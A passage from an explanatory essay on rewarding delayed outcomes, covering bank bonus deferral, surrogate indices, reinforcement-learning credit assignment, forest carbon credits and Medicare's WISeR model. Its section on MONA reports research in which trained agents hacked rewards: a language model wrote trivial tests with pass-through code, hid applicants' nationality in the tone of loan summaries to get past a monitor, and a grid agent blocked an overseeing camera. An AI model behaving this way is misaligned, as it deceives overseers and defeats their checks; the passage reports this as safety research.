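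When outside offers are poor, the bank can also get the manager to take more care by raising the bonus. Moderate deferral then increases care only if waiting reveals more about a careful manager than about a careless one. In the model, a very long compulsory wait reduces care whatever the outside offers, because more care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to postpone.

Adding a clawback rule for bonuses makes no difference in the model, because a bank that has to wait four years instead of three already chooses to make the bonus depend on the fourth year's results. If managers have good outside offers, the bank also replaces some of the bonus with fixed salary, which the rule doesn't cover. Extending clawback to salaries could make strict deferral useful for these managers.

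The 2015 paper has a related result for an agent who both wins deals and checks their quality. A bank that badly wants new business may pay some bonuses just for closing deals. If the regulator forces the bank to defer those bonuses, it will find it worthwhile to tie them to how the deals turn out, and diligence rises. If the agent needs little encouragement to win deals, the bank has no such bonuses to convert, and compulsory deferral can reduce diligence by making it more expensive to reward.

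Some evidence supports the theory's assumption that banks restructure pay. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colonnello and colleagues that documents changes to fixed pay or the size of bonuses, but the study doesn't show whether bankers became more or less careful. The theory also leaves out repeated decisions. A banker who makes new loans every year and has several years' bonuses at stake might be more careful than one who makes a single choice.

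Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that regulators first require shareholders to fund more of the bank with their own money. Shareholders who stand to lose more will want careful managers and can choose pay dates to suit each job. A single rule cannot suit executives, traders and risk managers alike, because their mistakes take different lengths of time to come to light. The recommendation is persuasive where regulators can raise capital requirements, and the model still allows for moderate deferral of pay where they cannot.

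### Paying as evidence arrives

A principal can make payment depend on the evidence instead of choosing a date in advance. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study a regulator that rewards a drug company according to trial results, for example by letting it sell the drug more widely. The company pays a fixed cost C to enter and can stop the trial at any time. The regulator wants to prevent a company with an ineffective drug from profiting on average, whatever rule it uses to decide when to stop.

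The contract uses a running evidence score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.4 for each patient who recovers and by 0.6 for each who does not. Suppose at most half of patients recover on an ineffective drug. The average multiplier is then at most 1, so the average score cannot exceed 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. Statisticians call a score with this property an e-process. If 14 of the first 20 patients recover, the score reaches 5.2.

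With payment at the end, the company receives C times the final score. If entry costs $1 million, the company earns $5.2 million by stopping at a score of 5.2, but with an ineffective drug it earns, on average, at most the entry cost. Chugg and colleagues prove that a contract with payment at the end deters ineffective drugs in this sense if and only if the reward divided by C is an e-process. Under such a contract, the tutoring firm could not have profited from noise by choosing when to stop.

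Paying along the way is harder, because the company keeps what it has received even if the evidence later weakens. The regulator can pay a fixed amount the first time the score reaches each of several milestones. An ineffective drug's score has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a, so a payment of r at that milestone costs the regulator at most r/a on average. If these averages add up to no more than C, the company still cannot profit on average from an ineffective drug.

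The table shows two contracts from the paper's simulations, scaled to an entry cost of $1 million.

| Score reached | Rewards concentrated early | Rewards concentrated late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 4 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 8 | $0.8 million | $6.4 million |
| Total | $2.8 million | $7.0 million |

A company whose score peaks at 5.2 earns $2 million under the first contract and $0.6 million under the second. If payment came at the end instead, it could have collected $5.2 million by stopping at the peak. In return for the smaller sum, it keeps the milestone payments even if the score later falls back to 1. Without a clawback, the regulator has to pay less for the same evidence.

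Impatience also changes how the company runs the trial. The company can choose how strongly each patient's result moves the score, as long as it decides before seeing that result. For a drug that cures 70% of patients, the score grows fastest in the long run if it is multiplied by 1.4 after each cure and by 0.6 after each failure. In simulations, a very patient company that used these multipliers earned at least 98% of the maximum possible from milestone payments. When each round of waiting reduced the value of money by 10%, a company using the same multipliers earned only 63% of the maximum under the contract with late rewards. Impatient companies did better with larger swings, which gave them a greater chance of reaching a milestone soon.

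Chugg and colleagues do not establish which schedule is better for the company. They value milestone payments in discounted money and a final payment by the discounted logarithm of its size, so the results are not comparable. The regulator's protection does not depend on either valuation, but it requires the stated reward to include everything the company gains. If a promising early score also raised the company's share price, an ineffective drug could still be profitable.

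## Can an early measure replace a late outcome?

Waiting 3.6 years to pay a loan officer gives a bank good evidence but makes the bonus more expensive. The bank could instead pay now, based on a forecast of the loan's outcome. An early measure that stands in for a late outcome is called a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

### Predicting the late outcome

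*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. The older one contains the early measures and the late outcome, but not who took part in the programme. The newer one comes from an experiment and contains the early measures and who took part, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet.

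Let S stand for the early measures, Y for the late outcome and X for facts known beforehand, such as a pupil's age. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the old data, of people with the same S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, old data].

The programme's estimated effect is the difference in average index between participants and non-participants in the new data, after adjusting for X. This estimate is right on average under three conditions. T is whether a person took part, D is which data set the person is in, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

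Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same X, those who took part do not differ from the rest in ways that affect their results. Random assignment guarantees this. If S(1) and Y(1) are a person's results with the programme and S(0) and Y(0) are the results without it, then in the new data

T ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X.

Surrogacy means that the early measures capture everything the programme does to the late outcome. Once we know S and X, knowing whether the person took part tells us nothing more about Y:

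T ⊥ Y | S, X.

Comparability means that the same early results lead to the same late outcomes in both sets of data:

D ⊥ Y | S, X.

Suppose a district cares about pupils' algebra scores two years from now. Its old records show that pupils' later algebra scores average

10 + 0.5 × (May arithmetic score) + 0.3 × (May word-problem score).

The district then tutors a randomly chosen half of a new group of pupils. In May the tutored pupils average 66 in arithmetic and 55 in word problems, and the others average 60 and 50. The index is 59.5 for the tutored pupils and 55 for the others, so the predicted effect is 4.5 points. If the groups average 59.3 and 54.9 two years later, the actual difference is 4.4 points, and the index gave the district a close estimate two years early.

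Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, GAIN raised participants' average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table shows what they would have concluded at different times.

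| Quarters of results used | Effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and the early gains later faded. After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year effect, while the effect measured up to then was nearly double the nine-year effect.

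Athey and colleagues could also check the conditions because they had the late outcomes. With six quarters of results, they found no significant violation of surrogacy, but comparability failed. People in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate may still have been accurate because a gap that affects participants and non-participants equally disappears when we subtract one group's outcomes from the other's.

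A designer who is still waiting for the late outcome cannot run these checks, and without the assumptions the data allow a wide range of effects. If we drop the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

Surrogacy can fail even if the programme works entirely through the early measures. Motivated pupils may do well in arithmetic in May and in algebra later, partly because they work hard in both years. If half of the 0.5 weight on arithmetic reflects motivation, a 6-point rise from tutoring adds 1.5 points to the later score instead of 3. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind make surrogates overstate long-term effects. Such causes can also produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the early measure and harms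 the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a different estimator for such cases.

### Paying on the prediction

Now suppose the district pays a tutoring firm $10 for each point it adds to a pupil's index. An hour of teaching adds 1 point to both May scores, which raises the index and the later algebra score by 0.8 each. An hour of drill on the arithmetic test's own questions adds 4 points to the arithmetic score but doesn't change the later algebra score.

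| Ten hours spent on | Rise in index | Payment | Rise in later algebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 8 | $80 | 8 |
| Drill | 20 | $200 | 0 |

A pupil who would have scored 60 and 50 now scores 100 and 50. The index predicts an algebra score of 75, which was right for pupils with those scores in the old records, but this pupil will get 55. Surrogacy has failed because knowing that the pupil was drilled changes the forecast even when we know both scores. Comparability has failed too, because a high arithmetic score no longer predicts as high an algebra score as it did in the old records.

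The district could refit the index once the algebra scores arrive. Suppose true arithmetic scores have a standard deviation of 10, the drill has added 20 points for a random half of the pupils, and the two May scores are otherwise unrelated. The drill then doubles the variance of the arithmetic scores without adding any information, so the weight on arithmetic falls from 0.5 to 0.25. An hour of drill now earns $10 and an hour of teaching $5.50. The new index predicts better, but the firm still earns more from drill, and a firm that teaches instead of drilling earns less than it did before the refit.

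Dropping the arithmetic test from the index would work better. Teaching would then earn the firm $3 an hour and drilling would earn nothing, and the district could raise the rate to make up the difference. The index would predict algebra less accurately, but the firm would have a reason to teach. The best predictor may not be the best thing to pay for, because a firm will put its hours where the weight times the points gained per hour is highest. A regression on old data doesn't account for how easily someone could inflate each measure.

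Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, many people who clicked went on to buy, so clicks predict purchases. But a clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks from people who aren't interested in the product. They suggest also measuring the time people spend on the website, and say that using several tests can similarly reduce teaching to the test. An extra measure helps when the same trick can't easily raise it, but an advertiser who is paid for both clicks and time can look for a way to inflate both.

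An early measure can also mislead without anyone gaming it. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (Kawato, 2026) discusses coupons, which may lead customers to buy sooner and stockpile without changing how much they buy in the long run.

Using a surrogate to evaluate is therefore much safer than using it to reward. An evaluator needs the old relationship between the surrogate and the outcome to hold only for what the firm actually did. If a district pays the firm based on the index, that relationship has to hold for everything the firm might do to raise the index, including things nobody had a reason to do when the old data were collected. An evaluation that decides whether the firm's contract is renewed is also a reward.

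Optimising a surrogate is less risky when there are few options and the people affected have no reason to game it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose a targeting policy, then checked it against revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Policies chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

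### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms face this problem because they run thousands of experiments a year, most for a few weeks, but care about results that come much later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

The participants agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix, and Sigerson and colleagues report that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same quantity they care about in the long run. They distrusted elaborate indices, partly because nobody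 could explain to decision-makers why the index had moved.

An early measure that correctly shows whether an effect is positive or negative is enough for deciding whether to launch a feature, but a reward usually depends on the effect's size. Pinterest tested a change to its notification badges that initially raised the number of daily users by 7%. The effect later shrank to 2.5%. The launch decision would have been right either way, but a team paid in proportion to the early figure would have received almost three times what the later figure justified.

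In some cases the early effect did reverse, often when a change affected the quality of content. Facebook removed some of the quality controls from its ranking for a random group of users, including those that limited clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them), but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. A bonus based on the first month would have rewarded Facebook's change and penalised YouTube's.

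One participant described how "metric gaming" makes a surrogate unreliable. Suppose past experiments that raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team could then send users a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

The participants preferred learning surrogates from past experiments over learning them from ordinary records, because people who use a platform heavily this week tend to still be using it next year for reasons unrelated to product changes. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the effect of advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign.

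Past experiments can make an early measure look more predictive than it is. If chance puts unusually active users in the treatment group, both the early and the late effect will look too large. A regression across many experiments will then find that early effects predict late ones, even if none of the tested changes had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and use the early effect in one half to predict the late effect in the other, because chance differences in one half don't carry over to the other.

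Most platforms have too few long experiments to learn a good surrogate this way, and those they have are a biased sample because teams tend to stop bad changes early. The report records expert opinion backed by published cases, and it acknowledges that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. It concludes that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

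### Carrying a late reward back to earlier steps

The same delay occurs in a learning system when a reward arrives many steps after the actions that led to it. The training method then has to assign some amount of credit to each of those actions.

Discounting reduces the credit an action gets for a later reward by a fixed proportion for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. An action that loses 1 point now and gains 10 points 300 steps later then looks bad, because the 10 points count as only 0.5. With a factor of 0.999, they count as 7.4 and the action looks good. Discounting assumes that distant rewards matter less, or that the action had less to do with them. It helps limit the effect of later luck on the credit for an early action, but it undervalues early actions that have large late effects.

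The simplest way to assign credit without discounting, known as the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the end and credit every action with the total reward. It needs no forecast and is right on average, but learning is slow because each action also gets credit or blame for luck at every other step.

Many systems instead learn a value estimate, V(s), which predicts the total reward still to come from state s. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the system adjusts its estimate:

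V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α is the learning rate. The estimate for each state moves towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, so the effect of a late reward spreads backwards through the states, but it can do so slowly. Suppose a task takes ten steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. After the first attempt, only the estimate for the last state has risen, to 0.1. The estimate for the first state first changes on the tenth attempt, when it rises by one ten-billionth. Methods that carry the effect of a reward back several steps at a time are faster.

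A value estimate is much like a surrogate index, with the current state as the early measure. It assumes that the state includes everything that matters for later rewards, which resembles surrogacy, and that the future will go as it did in the data, which resembles comparability. When either assumption fails, the system credits the wrong actions. Later rewards can correct the estimate if training continues long enough to include them. If the designer ends every attempt early and uses the estimate in place of later rewards, the policy can exploit the estimate's errors, just as the firm exploited the index.

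*RUDDER* (2018) divides the final reward among the steps. A neural network processes the whole attempt and predicts the total reward, and each step is rewarded by how much it changes that prediction. If the prediction after each of five steps is 2, 2, 7, 7 and 10, the steps receive 2, 0, 5, 0 and 3. As with progress rewards, the intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the rewards add up to the final prediction. As long as any difference between that prediction and the true total is also added to the reward, every attempt receives its true total and the best policy stays the same.

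This can make learning much faster. On a small artificial task with the reward delayed by 10 steps, the Monte Carlo method took about three times as long to learn as RUDDER, and Q-learning, a standard method based on value estimates, took about 19 times as long. With a delay of 35 steps, they took about 13 and 100 times as long. RUDDER itself took only about 10% longer to learn with a delay of 50 steps than with a delay of 10.

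RUDDER assumes that the network can learn from past attempts which steps mattered. If skilled policies also happen to take a useless action early on, the network may use that action to predict success and assign it credit. The total reward would still be right, but the policy would learn to repeat the useless action until more varied attempts corrected the prediction.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several alternatives. One spreads an attempt's total reward equally over its steps, which requires no model but rewards useless steps as much as useful ones. Another learns a reward for each action so that the rewards in an attempt add up as closely as possible to its total. This assumes that the actions' contributions are additive, but many are not. Suppose a task gives 1 point for taking a key and opening a door, and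 nothing for either alone. If the four combinations are equally common in the data, the best additive fit gives 0.75 for doing both, −0.25 for doing neither and 0.25 for doing only one, so an agent is rewarded for taking the key even if it ignores the door.

### Approval in place of later rewards

All of these methods reward early actions for what happens later, so if the final reward has a flaw, they also reward early actions that help to exploit it. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoid rewarding early actions for later outcomes.

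In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards. Under MONA, it learns to choose the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. This is the same as setting the discount factor to zero and adding the forecast to the reward. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

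MONA is designed to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the reward. They tested it in three environments.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high recorded reward but did badly on separate, good-quality tests. With MONA, the model received the same rewards for each step, but its choice of tests earned no credit for the code that passed them. It earned a lower recorded reward but wrote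 better code. The researchers had to instruct the model to be a "bad programmer" at the start, since it could already solve most of the problems, and they think this affected how it learned.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than this, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was rewarded for rejecting, more doubtfully than otherwise identical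 Welsh ones. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still produced the hidden code. So in this environment, MONA's advantage came mostly from cutting the link between the two steps and hardly at all from good forecasts.

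The third environment is a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained to look far ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to block the camera.

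The researchers varied the quality of the forecasts in the grid. With accurate forecasts, the agent only needed to look one step ahead. With noisy ones, it had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of look-ahead distances at which it performed strongly and left the camera alone. With no forecasts, it had to look further ahead to solve the task, but it was less likely to cheat than with very noisy forecasts.

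These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but Farquhar and colleagues chose environments with a known exploit, and the two that used language models had only two steps. A further experiment with simulated auctions was inconclusive because ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

MONA depends heavily on where the forecasts come from. In one test, the researchers gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The policy soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the copy responded to it. Expert forecasters could cause the same problem if they noticed the hidden signal and correctly predicted a high reward. The same would probably happen if an overseer kept adjusting the forecasts to match the policy's results. MONA's safety comes from ignoring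 the outcomes of the actions it rewards, which is hard to reconcile with a surrogate index's reliance on past outcomes for its accuracy.

MONA's policy cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts of how well an expert would do from each point onwards are correct, MONA's policy earns at least as much recorded reward as the expert. But ordinary training will usually earn more. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought it better to watch for exploits in those systems and fix them.

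MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The model also gains from any action that merely looks useful to the overseer. If a district paid a tutoring firm for lesson plans that an experienced teacher judged promising, the firm would have no reason to drill students for the May test, but it would have a reason to write plans that persuade the teacher.

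## How should a rule treat results that are later undone?

A delayed outcome can occur as predicted and later be undone. A forest may store carbon for twenty years and then burn down, or an insurer may refuse a treatment in autumn that the patient then gets in spring. The designer can reward such a result once or keep rewarding it for as long as it lasts.

### What a reversible result is worth

Suppose a landowner's trees store carbon worth $10 a year to a buyer. The buyer discounts future money at 5% a year, and each year there is a 3% chance that fire destroys the trees. The trees are still standing after t years with probability exp(−0.03t), and a dollar at that date is worth exp(−0.05t) now. Adding up all future years gives

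10/(0.05 + 0.03) = $125.

Trees that could never burn would be worth 10/0.05, or $200.

A single payment of $125 is right on average, but it leaves the landowner no reason to prevent a fire. Suppose clearing dead wood would cut the yearly risk to 1%. The trees would then be worth 10/0.06, or $167, so clearing would be worthwhile if it cost less than $2.50 a year, but a landowner who already has the $125 won't pay for it. The landowner may also stop taking precautions that were factored into the price. If that raises the risk to 8%, the trees are worth only $77 and the buyer has overpaid by $48.

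If the buyer instead pays $10 for each year the trees stand, the landowner loses the remaining payments in a fire and will clear the wood whenever clearing it costs less than $2.50 a year. The buyer doesn't have to know the risk of fire. If it is really 6%, the trees and the yearly payments are both worth $91 on average.

With yearly payments, somebody has to check the trees, and an inspection costing $1 a year adds $12.50 over their expected life. The landowner also has to wait for the money. Suppose planting costs $100 now and the landowner discounts money at 10% instead of 5%. Payments of $10 a year are then worth $77 to the landowner, so the landowner won't plant. Payments of $13 a year would be enough, but they would cost the buyer $162.50 for trees worth $125. The buyer could instead offer $60 now and $5.20 a year, which is worth $100 to the landowner and costs the buyer $125. But the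 landowner would then spend at most $0.80 a year on clearing.

### Escrow, reserves and insurance

An escrow account can hold part of the payment until the result has lasted an agreed time. The landowner might get $80 now and another $100 in ten years if the trees are still standing, which also costs the buyer $125 on average. The landowner then has an incentive to favour results that last just beyond the release date, and to hide damage until then.

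In a shared reserve, many landowners contribute to a fund that makes up for losses. Suppose 100 landowners each receive $200, the price of a permanent result, and split the cost of every loss equally. Each landowner pays for only 1% of the loss from a fire on their own land. If everyone contributes at the same rate, the reserve is also most attractive to owners of land that burns easily.

With insurance, the landowner receives $200, has to repay it if the trees burn, and pays an insurer to cover that debt. At a 3% risk, a fair premium is $6 a year. An insurer that inspects the land could lower the premium to $2 for landowners who clear the wood. An insurer that can't see who clears it could charge everyone the same premium in advance and make each landowner pay the first 20% of any loss.

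The table compares these arrangements for a landowner who discounts at 5%, like the buyer.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Most the landowner would spend on clearing, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment | Buyer | $0 |
| Yearly payment | Landowner | $2.50 |
| Escrow for ten years | Landowner, then buyer | $1.32 for ten years, then $0 |
| Reserve shared by 100 landowners | All 100 equally, or the buyer if the reserve runs out | $0.025 |
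| Insurance, cheaper for cleared land | Insurer | $2.50 |
| Insurance, same premium for all, 20% of loss excluded | Insurer 80%, landowner 20% | $0.50 |

Insurance looks as good as yearly payment here only if the insurer inspects the land and stays in business. An insurer can also raise its prices or leave the market after a few bad fire seasons, while the buyer may need protection for a century.

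A reserve has to be much larger if losses tend to happen together. Suppose each of 100 equal forests has a 10% chance of burning down while the reserve covers it. The expected loss is 10 forests. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation is 3, so a reserve of 16 forests covers losses up to two standard deviations above the average. If droughts make the forests burn together, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two, the standard deviation is 13.7 and the same margin requires a reserve of 37 forests.

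### California's forest carbon credits

California limits greenhouse gas emissions from large companies and lets them meet part of their obligation with carbon credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. *Carbon Offsets* (Cullenward and Burtraw, 2022) reports that companies in California used nearly 139 million credits from 2013 to 2020. About 80% of all credits came from the state's rules for forests.

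A company that uses a forest credit emits carbon dioxide whose effects are practically permanent, but the trees that store carbon to offset it can burn. California therefore requires the storage to last 100 years. A landowner who deliberately cuts the trees has to replace the credits. If fire or disease kills the trees, the state cancels credits from a shared reserve called the buffer pool, to which every forest project contributes some of its credits.

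Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, estimated that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of the whole pool in less than a decade. That was at least 95% of the credits projects had contributed to cover 100 years of fires. A single disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits set aside for disease and insects.

Small contributions cover only very small risks. If a project sets aside 4% of its credits for fire, those credits can cover average losses of about 0.04% of its carbon a year for a century. If it lost 0.3% a year instead, it would lose about 26% over the century.

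Badgley and Cullenward (2022) later called the pool "effectively insolvent" in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*. This goes further than their numbers support, because about four fifths of the pool remained. The pool could still last, since credits contributed for other risks can also cover fires, new projects keep adding credits, and a few terrible fire seasons may not represent the next 90 years. But the other credits have their own risks to cover, and new projects bring new forests that can burn. There is strong evidence that California set the fire contribution too low, but whether the pool runs out depends on future fires and contributions.

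The dispute also concerns how the state originally set the contributions. Grist reports that a growing number of forest ecologists, climate modellers and policy experts think the pool never had a sound scientific basis. It cites CarbonPlan, the non-profit where Badgley worked on the study, which counted at least six large projects that burned within five years.

The pool is also weak because it holds the same kind of credits it insures. Cullenward and Burtraw note criticism that some forest credits may not represent real climate benefits. If a landowner receives credits for protecting trees that nobody was going to cut, that landowner's contribution to the pool cannot make up for a real loss.

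Charging owners of riskier forests more would make the program less attractive to them. It would encourage them to clear undergrowth only if making the forest safer also lowered their contribution. Landowners could bear part of each loss themselves, but an owner whose forest has just burned down may have little money left.

The European Union's carbon removal regulation, adopted in 2024, separates permanent removals, which must store carbon for several centuries, from temporary storage in farmland and forests (at least five years) and in long-lasting products (at least 35 years). Certified units for temporary storage expire when monitoring ends, unless the operator extends the monitoring. Operators are liable if stored carbon is released during the monitoring period, and the detailed rules can provide for shared reserves or insurance to cover such losses.

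Buying a unit that expires is closer to renting storage than to owning it. If storage is worth $10 a year and the discount rate is 5%, five guaranteed years are worth about $44 and permanent storage is worth $200. The buyer has to find new storage when the unit expires, but no reserve has to cover fires for a century. Expiry helps only if buyers treat the unit as temporary. If a company uses a five-year unit to justify a permanent emission and never renews it, the emission is no longer offset, just as if the forest had burned down.

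### WISeR

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring advance approval. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial in six states. In each state, a technology company reviews certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can request approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays.

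Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they avert. The true outcome is avoiding treatment that would not have helped, but the measure is the estimated cost of the treatments the companies deny.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the formula. For a denied request, the company receives

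average cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The average cost comes from recent Medicare payments for the same treatment in the same state, adjusted to local prices. The discount is the share of such bills that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the company scores on measures such as accuracy and speed. If the average cost is $1,000, the discount is 10% and the quality multiplier is 100%, the company earns $225 for a denial.

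The company earns nothing for an approval. The table shows how the guide treats a denial when the patient later gets care.

| After the denial | Effect on the company's payment |
|---|---|
| The doctor asks again within 120 days and the company approves | No payment for the denial |
| The doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal for payment | CMS withholds the payment or takes it back |
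| The doctor asks again after 120 days and the company approves | No repayment listed |
| The patient gets a different treatment that Medicare pays for | No deduction listed |

CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before calculating payments, to catch denials reversed on resubmission. It may pay half of the projected total earlier and correct the amount afterwards. Appeals can take longer, so CMS can also recover payments from earlier quarters, usually by subtracting them from the next payment.

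If a doctor makes a new request after the 120-day limit, say on day 130, and the company approves it, Medicare pays for the treatment, but the guide doesn't require the company to return the $225 it received for averting that spending. The guide also treats the request as new for payment purposes, so denying it could apparently earn the company a second payment. But CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that companies receive only one payment per patient for a given treatment. The companies' contracts with CMS, which take precedence over the guide, may settle this.

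The formula also leaves out spending on the patient's other care. If a patient who is refused a $1,000 injection has a $20,000 operation instead, Medicare spends more, but the company still earns $225.

### Does the threat of reversal discourage wrongful denials?

Critics of WISeR, including some lawmakers according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*, argue that paying companies a share of averted spending encourages them to deny care. CMS answers in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a human clinician must review every denial, that CMS audits decisions and can remove inaccurate companies, and that companies bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions. Companies also lose their payment if an appeal succeeds.

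These safeguards reduce the profit from wrongful denials but may not eliminate it. When a payment is taken back, the company loses only the cost of the extra review. Suppose a wrongful denial earns $225 if it stands and the extra review costs $50 if it is reversed. Denying then pays better than approving unless more than 82% of wrongful denials are reversed within the time limits. If only 30% are reversed, CMS would have to add a fine of $475 per reversal to remove the gain.

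The quality multiplier adds only a limited penalty. A company with 10,000 paid denials at $225 each earns $2.25 million. If its quality score falls to the lowest level, it loses a tenth of that, which another 1,112 denials at the reduced rate would make up. Removal from the programme is a much stronger threat, as long as CMS's audits can detect wrongful denials.

The company also decides whether to reverse its own denials, and it loses the $225 it would otherwise earn if it approves a resubmission. Yearly payments encourage a landowner to keep protecting the trees, but here they would encourage the company to keep refusing the patient. Extending the 120-day window would therefore work better if an independent reviewer judged the resubmissions. Appeals already go to someone else, but only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay.

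The exemption for reliable doctors creates a similar conflict. A doctor who submits at least ten requests and gets 90% approved can normally skip the reviews for at least a year, so the company can't earn anything from that doctor's requests during that time. But it also saves the cost of reviewing them, which may matter more if nearly all of them deserve approval.

Early results show that the programme reduces treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months of 2026, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that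 the researchers found no significant change in treatments that didn't need approval, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

Neprash says they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only be delayed. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Treatment postponed from June to August counts as a reduction in care in a study that ends in June.

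Hanson also describes letters in which CMS questioned four of the six companies about delays, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. In February, CMS wrote that Zyter, the company in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews. But a doctor who doesn't know about a denial can't contest it, and the 120 days run from the decision. The letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but not how many patients went without necessary care.

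Opponents have not ended the trial. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, which allowed opponents to force a vote on repeal. The Senate rejected repeal in July, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A House committee voted in June to cut off the programme's funding, but Hanson reports that the bill stalled.

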